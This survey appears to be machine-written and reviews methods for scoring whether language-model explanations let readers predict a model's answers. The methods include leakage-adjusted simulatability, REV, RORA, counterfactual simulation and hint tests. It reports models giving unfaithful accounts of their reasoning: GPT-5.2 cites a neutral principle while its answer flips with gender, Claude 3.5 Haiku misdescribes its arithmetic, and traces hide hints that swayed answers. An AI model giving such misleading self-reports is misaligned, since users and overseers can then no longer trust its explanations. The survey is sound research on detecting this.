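# Measuring whether a language model's explanations let readers predict its answers and trace its reasoning

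## What it means for an explanation to be predictable and traceable

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. It answers questions by producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Users often want reasons as well as answers, and current models supply them fluently. A doctor may want to check why a model favours one diagnosis, and an engineer may want to know how it will behave on cases nobody has tested. Both need the explanation to describe the model accurately, but they cannot tell whether it does from the text alone.

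Researchers have therefore tried to score explanations by what they let a reader do. Predictability is how well a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers. Traceability is how clearly a reader can follow each conclusion back to earlier steps, both in the written explanation and in what the model did. The *explained model* is the one whose answers and explanations researchers score, and the *predictor* is the person or second model that tries to predict its answers.

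### How a model comes to write an explanation

A *self-explanation* is any explanation a model gives of its own answer. There are two common forms, described here in the notation of *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). With a *chain of thought*, the model first generates intermediate reasoning e from the question x, and then the answer o from x and e. With a *post-hoc explanation*, it first generates o from x alone, and then a justification e from x and o. One complete chain of thought for one question is a *trace*, and its units, usually sentences or paragraphs, are *steps*.

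There is a technical reason to think that a model's written steps can help produce its answer. The model generates each token in one forward pass, a single run of the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue from results in complexity theory that a fixed stack cannot in general carry out a search whose length depends on the problem, because the model would have to choose each move based on the last one and decide when to stop. Writing gets around this limit by letting the model record a partial result, read it back as input, and continue from there. In an idealised setting, a transformer (the standard design for language models) that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any t(n)-step computation on a Turing machine.

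That result concerns what writing makes possible, not whether a particular model uses what it writes when it answers a particular question. Chen and colleagues note that models learn to explain by imitating people who explain human decisions. Those explanations contain no record of what happened in the model's own layers.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a post-hoc explanation as a separate computation, a further forward pass that starts from the answer the model has already given. The information that drove the decision may still be in the model, but nothing guarantees that the second computation uses it, so the model could build a believable explanation from the answer alone.

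A chain of thought comes between the question and the answer, but it can still misrepresent how the model reached that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a transformer does many things in parallel across many components, while text presents one step at a time. For 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall a memorised fact, match the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division all at once, then write out a long division. The paper cites a case in which Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 partly through features that work like a lookup table, for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had reached the total, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the lookup.

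### A convincing explanation that is wrong about the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight or four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue straight. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. Many people would accept that reason. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that continuing straight would kill the four women. A reader who believed the explanation would expect the model to continue straight again. Instead, it chose to swerve into the men, and neither of its explanations mentioned gender.

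*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a human reader, and here it is high. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the answer. Here it is poor, because the stated principle applied equally to both versions of the dilemma but the answer changed. *Simulatability* is how accurately a predictor can work out the explained model's answers, and here the explanation led the reader to predict the wrong one. The swapped dilemma is a *counterfactual question*, a changed version of the original that tests what readers learn about the model from its explanation. A single pair of answers should be read with caution, because models can answer the same question differently on two runs. But Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same reversal on the same dilemma, which makes it less likely that the change was due to chance.

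Chen and colleagues also point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it but useless to a person trying to predict its answers. Explanations can also become more plausible while becoming less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models explain a decision by editing the input in a way that should reverse it. One style of prompt produced smaller edits that matched human reasons better but reversed the model's decision less reliably.

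### Where the ideas come from

Simulatability began as a property of whole models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term, and separated transparency (how the model works) from post-hoc explanation (what other information the model can give a user). A model is simulatable, the strictest sense of transparency, if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. Large enough linear models and decision trees also fail this test, so Lipton concluded that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A language model with billions of parameters falls far short of it. Lipton also warned that developers who tune post-hoc explanations to please people may, intentionally or not, produce explanations that sound right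 but mislead, and compared this to admissions officers who cite "leadership" or "originality" for decisions based on race or gender.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, moved the test from the model to the explanation. In what they call forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must produce the model's output, correct or not, without having to work through the model's parameters. They also proposed "counterfactual simulation", by which they meant asking what change to the input would produce a different output. Later authors, including Chen and colleagues, use nearly the same phrase for a task in which the researcher changes the input and the predictor says how the model will answer.

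The standard distinction between plausibility and faithfulness owes most to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They worried, for example, that a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending alongside a persuasive explanation might mistake that explanation for the model's real reasons. They reject human approval as a test of faithfulness because people cannot judge it: "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". People who rate explanations compare them with how a sensible person would reason, which measures plausibility. Whether the model's answer is correct is not a test of faithfulness either, because a faithful explanation must also report the reasons behind wrong answers.

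They extend the point to studies in which explanations help people do a task. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model used.

People can still help test whether an explanation is faithful, and much of the later work depends on this. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list forward simulation as one way to test an explanation. They reason that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. The reader commits to a prediction, which is then checked against the model's actual output, so the reader's opinion of the explanation is not part of the measurement. Chen and colleagues used this kind of test to find that plausibility did not track prediction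 accuracy.

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. Any explanation short enough to read is an approximation and loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They called for degrees of faithfulness, assessed by model, task and region of inputs. Six years later, the field has many partial measures but no agreed one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because each test is a proxy for a decision process that nobody can observe directly, and different tests can give conflicting results.

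### What a reader might predict, and what a reader might trace

A reader can try to predict at least three things about a model. The first is its answer to the question that the explanation accompanies, which is called forward simulation. A language model's chain of thought that ends "so it must be B" gives this answer away, a problem called *leakage*, and a correct prediction is then not evidence of understanding. The second is the next step in a partial trace, which would matter to anyone supervising a model while it works. Forward simulation and the tests of Chen and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues don't measure this, since they all score answers. The third is the model's answers to other questions, as in the car dilemma. This is the most demanding, since the reader has to extract a rule from the explanation and apply it somewhere new.

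Traceability involves a question about the text and a question about the model. The first is whether the text shows what each conclusion rests on, which a careful reader can check without knowing anything about the model. Barez and colleagues use the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A good trace applies Pythagoras to get 13 for the third side, then adds the three sides to get 30. The last step rests on the 13 and the two given lengths. A *premise link* is a marked connection from a step to the earlier step or given fact that supports it. To check what each conclusion rests on, the reader needs *legibility*, meaning that a human can read and follow the text, and *coverage*, meaning that the trace contains all the reasoning required to reach the same answer.

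The model may not have relied on the steps it wrote. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which the model miscalculates a triangle's third side as 16, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" without comment. Nothing earlier in the trace produces the 13, so the model must have got it from some computation that the text does not contain. A trace can also include steps the model did not need. If the line "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from a trace for the square root of 144, the model may still answer 12. *Step importance* is how much a step changes what the model writes or answers next. Researchers measure it with experiments like this deletion because reading the trace cannot establish it. How well human readers can guess it is a separate empirical question.

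Nwadike and colleagues similarly distinguish valid traces, whose steps are correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with one another, from faithful traces, which reflect the information the model relied on. Validity is close to traceability in the text, but a list of true statements can be valid without showing the reader which of them supports the conclusion.

### Describing the reasoning and causing the answer

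In a LessWrong summary of their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues distinguish two properties that are often both called "faithful". An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it correctly describes the model's reasoning, and causal faithfulness if it helped produce the answer. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so it cannot have caused it, but it may still describe the reasoning correctly. For the reverse case, Barez and colleagues suggest adding a false line to the triangle prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". If the model copies this line into its last step and answers 32, that step produced the answer, but the trace doesn't show that the number came from the prompt.

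So an experiment showing that a step is causal gives only partial reassurance. Barez and colleagues accept this but still think such experiments are worthwhile, because the reader at least learns that the visible steps contributed to the answer. Mayne and colleagues focus on description instead. They expect better models to do more of their reasoning inside a single forward pass, so explanations will cause the answer less and less often. The complexity argument that Nwadike and colleagues rely on implies a limit to this trend, but only for problems that really need many dependent steps.

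### The hint test

The older way to catch unfaithful explanations is to plant a cause and see whether the explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), and Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues applied it to newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

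1. Ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count the chain of thought as faithful if it mentions the hint, and as unfaithful if it does not.

Turpin and colleagues used a subtler cue, arranging the options so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks and that the explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the cue was an explicit hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

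Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the pattern on three small models, where at least 80% of the switched answers came without any mention of the hint. They dispute what this means, arguing that a trace compresses a great deal of computation into a few sentences, so one that omits the hint may only be incomplete. To test this, they sampled many traces for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the rate at sixteen samples reached nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. With hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra samples made little difference. These results are only weakly reassuring, because a user normally sees one trace. To detect mentions, they used an *autorater*, a language model prompted to grade text against a written rubric. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions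 it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When they reran two of their other comparisons on traces that contained no hint words, the findings held.

The test also works only on models that are misled by hints. Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to reliably ignore the hints, and that Anthropic dropped the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Whether chain of thought counts as an explanation

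Barez and colleagues conclude from the hint results, the silent corrections and the parallel computation that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They were responding to papers that present chain of thought as a way to interpret the model. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought did this, including 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. They would still use chain of thought for communication, but would require causal checks before anyone relies on it to explain the model.

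The recommendation is sound, but the title claims more than the evidence supports. Parallel computation shows that a trace leaves things out, not that what it includes is false, and Barez and colleagues do not require a one-to-one match between text and computation. They also concede that much of the evidence about internal mechanisms comes from smaller models. An omission matters to a reader if the omitted part would change the next answer. In the car dilemma it did, so the omission was as harmful to prediction as a false statement would have been.

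In their opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues call self-explanations highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very useful. They doubt that these explanations are faithful because, in their view, models lack access to the process that generates their outputs, because asking for an explanation can itself change the decision, and because models' tendency to flatter or invent can produce coherent but misleading reasons. They also distrust the usual tests of faithfulness. Many of these tests change the input and observe the output, assuming that the model treats similar inputs similarly, but deleting a comma can change a model's answer.

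They propose judging explanations by actionability, or whether they help people make better decisions, in addition to faithfulness, and say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This conflicts with their suggestion that people read self-explanations as arguments to weigh, regardless of how the model reached its answer. A doctor can weigh an argument about a diagnosis on its merits, but an auditor who asks why a model rejected an applicant needs the actual cause. The paper includes no experiments, and a footnote sets simulatability aside as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, even though it is the only test discussed here that is scored against the model's own answers rather than people's impressions of the text.

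## Predicting the answer to the same question, and the problem of leaked answers

The simplest way to measure simulatability is to have the predictor guess the same answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it:

1. Give the explained model a question x, and record its answer o and its explanation e.
2. Show the predictor x alone and ask what the model answered.
3. Show the predictor x and e together and ask again.
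4. Repeat over many questions, then subtract the accuracy in step 2 from the accuracy in step 3.

The predictor tries to predict the explained model's actual answer, even if that answer is wrong. Step 2 matters because many answers are easy to guess. A predictor who knows the capital of France can correctly predict most models' answers about it without learning anything about the models. On a single question, the gain is 1 if the explanation changes a wrong prediction to a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

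This subtraction does not correct for leakage. If the question is hard and the explanation is "the answer is B", the predictor goes from guessing to certainty, which produces the largest possible gain. An explanation can also leak the answer without naming it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model asked whether marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to passing out, death or exhaustion. The model's explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone who has seen the three options can pick the right one from that sentence without reading the question.

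Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time on one of their datasets and 97% on the other, so discarding every leaking explanation would leave very little to score. Leaks are this common partly because an argument that establishes its conclusion also reveals it. They therefore kept the leaking explanations and limited their influence on the total score.

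### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Their score, LAS, requires a third prediction, in which the predictor sees the explanation without the question. If it still gets the model's answer right, the item counts as leaking (k = 1), and otherwise as non-leaking (k = 0). With g for the gain on one item, and n₁ and n₀ for the number of items in each group, the score is the plain average of the two groups' mean gains:

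$$\text{LAS}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0} g_i+\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1} g_i\right)$$

Suppose that the explanations leak the answer for 60 of 100 items. The predictor gets 57 of these right with the explanation and 48 without, a gain of 9/60 or 0.15. On the other 40 it gets 22 right with the explanation and 26 without, a gain of −4/40 or −0.10. The raw gain over all 100 items is (79 − 74)/100 = 0.05. The adjusted score is the mean of the two groups' gains, (0.15 − 0.10)/2 = 0.025.

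The score halves only because the weights change. Leaking items carry 60% of the weight in the raw gain and half in LAS. If 90 items leaked, with the same mean gain in each group, the raw gain would rise to 0.125 and LAS would stay at 0.025, so a model can't improve its LAS just by leaking more often. But leaking items still carry half of the weight, and in this example they are the only reason the score is positive. LAS alone doesn't show the most useful number here, the −0.10, which means that the predictor did better without the explanations when they did not give the answer away. Anyone who reports LAS should also report the two gains separately.

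Hase and colleagues tested LAS on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both come with human explanations (in collections called CoS-E and e-SNLI). The explained models and the predictor were all versions of T5-Base, a small language model with 220 million parameters. On CommonsenseQA, the predictor was right 92% of the time when it read explanations from a model that answered first and explained afterwards, and 90% of the time when it read human explanations. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3 percentage points, against 14.7 for the human explanations. The best method, which wrote an explanation for every option before choosing one, scored 10.3 on CommonsenseQA and 6.7 on SNLI, where human explanations scored 4.3.

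Small differences in LAS mean little. When the researchers retrained everything from two new random starting points, the score of −1.3 changed to 0.3 in one run and 6.3 in the other. When they replaced T5 with another predictor, RoBERTa, the score for human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.3 to −1.1. This instability is hard to avoid on a dataset where 97% of explanations leak, because half of the score then depends on the remaining 3%.

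The first three authors also took the predictor's role on 600 items. For 468 of them, they agreed with T5 about whether the explanation leaked the answer, and most of the disagreements were leaks that T5 had missed. But crowd workers' ratings of the explanations did not correlate with LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

### REV: what the explanation adds to a restatement

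Accuracy is a coarse measure because it doesn't change when an explanation raises a predictor's confidence in a correct prediction from 55% to 95%. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) scores probabilities instead and subtracts a different baseline. It is meant to address vacuous explanations, which merely join the question and the answer into a statement. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", a vacuous explanation would be "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

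This restatement, b, is the baseline. One evaluator model, g′, reads b and gives a probability for the answer. A second, g, reads b together with the explanation e. The score is

$$\text{REV}=\log g[e,b](o)-\log g'[b](o)$$

If g′ gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and g gives it 0.8, REV is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. An explanation that adds nothing to the restatement scores about zero, and one that points to a different answer scores below zero. The average REV over a dataset estimates conditional V-information, which is how much a text helps a particular family of models, V, predict an answer when they already have a baseline text. Ordinary information theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, but V-information depends on the reader, so a proof has no V-information for a reader that cannot follow it.

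Vacuous explanations scored low on REV in ECQA, an improved set of human explanations for CommonsenseQA. They scored high on LAS and on rationale quality (RQ), a similar measure of accuracy gain from Wiegreffe and colleagues that doesn't adjust for leakage. Chen, Brahman and colleagues also used REV to score chains of thought from two large models of the time, GPT-3 and LaMDA. The average scores were close, at 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. The reasoning supported whatever answer the model gave. Giving credit for wrong answers is a strength when the goal is to understand a model, since a good account of a mistake should lead the reader to the mistake, though the paper lists it as a limitation.

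A more serious problem is that both of REV's evaluators learn from correct answers and human explanations, not from the explained model's behaviour. REV therefore measures how well a text justifies an answer to a T5 model. It also doesn't check whether the explanation is true. LAS is unstable, but it does train its predictor on the explained model's answers.

### RORA: removing the words that leak

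The REV baseline causes trouble of its own. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if the restatement already makes the answer nearly certain, even an excellent explanation has almost no room to add anything. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, subtract a question-only baseline instead, and try to neutralise the leak inside the explanation:

1. They train a small, weak classifier to predict the answer from the explanation alone. It is too simple to follow an argument, so the words it relies on are probably giveaways.
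2. A T5 model rewrites only those words, once for each possible answer. The same explanation now exists in a version that hints at "true" and a version that hints at "false".
3. They train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on any cue that stops working from one version to another.
4. From the log-probability that this evaluator gives the answer, they subtract the log-probability from a model that sees only the question.

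Blanking out the words that give away the answer does not work, because the blank can itself be a clue. In English, a blank before the main verb often replaces a negation.

The scores were tested on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written explanation is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. A good score should be high for this explanation, hardly change when "The answer is True" is appended, and be low for a text that only repeats the answer.

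| Score | Facts | Facts plus the answer | Question and answer restated | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

The metrics use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. Only RORA gives the intended order. LAS is undefined in two columns because every item leaked, so the non-leaking group was empty and the formula divided by zero. LAS would also be undefined for a set of chains of thought that all end by stating the answer, which makes it a poor fit for how models explain themselves today.

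REV did much better on ECQA, where the options change from question to question and a restatement does not mark which of its words are the answer. But Jiang and colleagues found that REV also gave a misleadingly high score, 0.436, to an "explanation" that repeated the question. Its evaluators see only the restatement, never the original question. RORA ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as crowd workers who judged how much new information each explanation contained. For individual explanations, RORA's correlation with those judgements was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV.

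RORA does not check whether the explanation is true or consistent, and too strong a penalty in step 3 pushes every score towards zero. A larger problem, which REV shares, is that the score does not show what the models would have answered. The four language models were given the answer with the question and had to justify it, so the score compares only their justifications. If a model reached an answer in some other way and then argued for it persuasively, none of the four steps would detect this.

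### FRAME: testing the scores themselves

Before either of these scores appeared, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, proposed three requirements for any score of this type. It should be highest when the "explanation" is the model's own answer. It should change when the meaning of the explanation changes, but not when only the wording changes. It should not depend on how well the explained model does its task. They tested three scores: a version of RQ, a score close to LAS but without the leakage adjustment, and one that used the explained model as its own predictor. None met all three requirements.

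The LAS-like score failed the first test on e-SNLI, where showing the predictor the model's actual answer raised accuracy by only 9 points. The predictor's general training already let it work out most answers unaided. When Chan and colleagues used predictors with no general training, the gain was 55 points, although on the CoS-E data the new score responded much less than RQ to changes in meaning. They tried the same idea on five volunteers by shifting every letter of 50 questions one place along the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The volunteers could no longer rely on what they knew, and the gain from seeing the model's answer rose from 52 to 72 points.

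Because FRAME treats leakage as a separate matter, its first requirement makes a pure leak the ideal explanation, and a score like RORA, which is designed to discount leaked answers, would fail it. The framework can therefore show that a score is insensitive, but not which explanations are good. Chan and colleagues come close to conceding this when they note that a bare answer reveals very little about anyone's reasoning and conclude that the field should move beyond such scores.

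### What is still in use

The problem that FRAME exposed persists with larger predictors. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, 2026) used language models of up to 15 billion parameters to predict the decisions of text classifiers. The predictors saw example decisions with explanations, then predicted decisions on new texts without explanations. The classifier was right on half of the test items, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Predictors given only the task and the label names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes with no information about the classifier.

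Explanations did little to improve the predictors' scores. For a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's explanation of "dentist" listed words about teeth and dentistry as evidence for that label. Another's listed words about scholarship and professors as evidence against it. The two methods had identical average scores. Poché and colleagues then hid the label names behind codes such as "Class_0" to force the predictors to use the explanations. A dummy explanation that named the class behind each code scored highest, so leakage had returned, this time through the explanation. They recommend including such a dummy in every comparison that hides the labels. Their predictors answered without reasoning first, and stronger predictors may make better use of explanations.

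Other studies try to prevent leaks from the start. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still uses simulatability, but only with explanations that point to parts of the input, so its approach is not available to researchers scoring free text. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which studies what happens when one model receives another's reasoning, finds the earliest segment of a trace that states the correct answer. A researcher could score only the text before that segment, although the earlier steps may already imply the answer.

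Few researchers still appear to use LAS, REV or RORA. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) used REV to check that its reasoning texts added information, but more recent papers apply information theory without using REV. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) computes how far each step of a chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, so a step that states the answer counts as very useful. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses V-information to compare what a monitor of limited ability can extract from the reasoning and from the output.

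The plain comparison with and without the explanation has lasted best, but researchers now usually apply it to a different question from the one the model explained. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) do this. Mayne and colleagues and *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) do the same and also normalise the gain.

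### Why one question is not enough

Even a perfect correction for leakage would not show whether the reasoning helped produce the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a chain of thought can be sufficient to determine the answer but not necessary, in which case changing it would not change the answer.

A same-question test also can't show whether the explanation holds for other questions. GPT-5.2's account of the car dilemma would have done well on such a test, and controlling for leakage would have made little difference, because the account gave a reason instead of just repeating the choice. But "avoid active measures" and "spare the women" predict the same answer to the original question, so only a changed question can tell them apart. Averaging over thousands of questions doesn't help, because each explanation is still tested only against the one answer that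 the model wrote it to fit.

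## Predicting the model's answers to changed questions

In 2023, Chen and colleagues built a test of free-text explanations around changed questions, and much of the later work adapts it:

1. The explained model answers a question x, which produces an answer o and an explanation e.
2. A question-writing model reads these and writes new questions that the explanation should help a reader predict.
3. A person reads x, o and e and decides, for each new question x′, which answer they imply, if any.
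4. The explained model answers the new questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the person's predictions.

In the paper's main example, GPT-4 was asked "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It answered yes, explaining that the sandwich contains bacon and that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork. Anyone who believes this explanation will expect another yes to "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?", but GPT-4 answered no. The explanation is factually correct and supports the first answer, but it leads readers to predict the second one wrongly. It does not indicate whether it is easy to find a café in Casablanca, so the person marks that question as unpredictable.

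Leakage is less of a problem here than in same-question tests, because the predictor has to answer a question the explanation was not written for.

### Precision and generality

Let C* be the set of new questions for which the person could infer an answer. For each of them, h(x′) is the inferred answer and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. Simulation precision is the share that match:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}[h(x')=o(x')]$$

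The term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the question-writing model produces 10 questions, the person can predict 6 of them, and 5 of those predictions match. Precision is 5/6, or 0.83. The 4 unpredictable questions don't affect the score. This share of predictable questions is realistic, because people judged about 59% of the generated questions predictable on StrategyQA, the main dataset. The score is coarse for a single explanation, since one more mismatch would lower it to 0.67.

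An explanation can get high precision by covering very little. "Muslims do not consume pork" settles fewer questions than "Humans do not consume meat", so Chen and colleagues added a second score, simulation generality. It is one minus the average similarity α between pairs of predictable questions:

$$\text{generality}=1-\frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x'\neq x''}\alpha(x',x'')$$

One of the three similarity measures divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of distinct words in both, ignoring common words such as "is" and "to". The pork belly question and "Is it difficult to find a pepperoni pizza in Casablanca?" share "find" and "Casablanca" out of eight distinct words, so α is 0.25. If these were the only predictable questions, generality would be 0.75. That seems high for two questions about buying pork in the same city, and it is partly because the measure counts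 "hard" and "difficult" as different words. For the same set of StrategyQA questions, average generality was 0.66 by word overlap but 0.30 by a measure that compares the meanings of whole sentences.

Explanations with higher generality were neither more nor less precise. The correlations between the two scores were all below 0.05.

### Why the person judges entailment

People disagree about what an explanation implies. In one example, a model was asked whether a monkey would outlive a human on average, and it answered no, explaining that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this explanation let a reader predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because it shows that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it didn't, because it doesn't mention turtles or sharks.

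Chen and colleagues therefore asked annotators whether the original question, answer and explanation together entail an answer to the new question, which is narrower than asking what the model will answer. Annotators could use common sense to fill gaps. For example, the explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails a yes to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", because pigs are omnivores. The explanation "Omnivores can eat meat" entails nothing about chopsticks, so the model's answer to that question can't be predicted from it.

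But the model may not treat pigs as omnivores, in which case it could answer no about the pigs and still be consistent with its explanation. Chen and colleagues decided that annotators should follow the explanation wherever it is relevant, however odd, and use human knowledge for whatever it leaves out, because testing the model's knowledge for every new question would take too long. This is also the right choice if the aim is to help users, who can fill the gaps only with their own knowledge. However, a mismatch then doesn't show whether the explanation misdescribed the model's reasoning or the model applied the stated rule with different facts.

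People still often disagreed on the narrower task. Three annotators who had passed an entrance exam judged each question. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.50 on StrategyQA and only 0.27 on Stanford Human Preference, where the model picks the better of two replies to a post. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, at 0.49 and 0.30, while GPT-3.5 did much worse. GPT-4 also tended to agree with people more on questions where they agreed more among themselves, with a correlation of 0.398 across 1,532 questions. Based on these results, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the predictor for the preference data and kept people for StrategyQA. Replacing people with GPT-4 seems reasonable for questions like those in StrategyQA, but the support for it is weaker on the preference data, where people agreed little with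 each other.

### What the 2023 experiments found

The explanations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, so the figures now matter mainly as results from a first use of the method. StrategyQA's questions have only two possible answers, so random guessing would match half the time. Precision on that dataset was 77.3% for GPT-3.5's chains of thought and 76.8% for its post-hoc explanations. For GPT-4, it was 81.1% for chains of thought and 83.9% for post-hoc explanations. Chen and colleagues had expected chains of thought to do better, because the model writes them before it answers, but neither type of explanation had a clear advantage on either dataset.

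Human explanations had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's on the same examples. The annotators explained their own answers and then answered the new questions themselves, so some of the gap may come from their trying to stay consistent with what they had just written. A model that answers each new question in a fresh conversation does not have its earlier explanation in context.

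To check that the test could detect a bad explanation, the researchers made the model justify the wrong answer to questions it had answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which is below chance, as expected if readers believed the false explanations and predicted accordingly. The test can therefore detect gross failures, but it is less certain whether it can rank two competent explanations.

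The same doubt applies to the paper's best-known result, that precision is unrelated to plausibility. For each question, Chen and colleagues collected four explanations (two types from each of two models), had people rate their plausibility, and correlated the ratings with precision. The average Pearson correlation was 0.012, and the average Spearman correlation was 0.021. Different annotators' ratings correlated at about 0.38, so the ratings contained some signal. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to please human raters may not make their explanations more predictive.

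The conclusion is probably right, but a near-zero correlation could also come from noise, because each correlation is based on only four explanations and each precision score on a handful of questions. The 2023 version of the paper claimed that neither score was noisy enough to explain the result, but the published version makes this claim only for plausibility. The finding is good evidence that readers can't identify the most predictive of several decent explanations by how convincing it seems. It is weaker evidence that plausibility and precision are unrelated in general, partly because the comparison left out the forced explanations of wrong answers, which were presumably both less plausible and less precise.

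### Does the explanation help at all?

Precision has no control condition, so a score of 80% doesn't show how much of the reader's success came from the explanation.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) included such a control and used GPT-4 as the predictor. Its yes-or-no questions describe scenarios on twelve topics related to safety, such as hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and power seeking. The questions have no objectively correct answers, so the predictor can't score well just by knowing the subject. Each scenario is a template with five gaps and fifteen possible phrases for each, and the test questions include phrases that never appear in the training questions. GPT-4 saw ten training questions from the same template and the explained model's answers to them, with or without explanations. It then estimated the probability that the model would answer yes to a test question,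 without seeing an explanation for that question.

The score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and actual probabilities, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Without explanations, the average was 0.10 for the first explained model and 0.08 for the second. With the models' own post-hoc explanations, it was 0.10 for both. Most of the second model's increase came from one topic, situational awareness, where the divergence rose from 0.12 to 0.27. Three other kinds of explanation, including lists of the words that most influenced the answer, did no better on average.

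To check whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues tested it on an artificial model that added up five weighted scores. A vague description of how the weights worked reduced the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16, so GPT-4 could use a good explanation when it had one. Ten human labellers then spent 40 hours each on a sample of the same task. Overall, no explanation type clearly helped them either, although some helped with hiring decisions. GPT-4 predicted better than the labellers on almost every topic.

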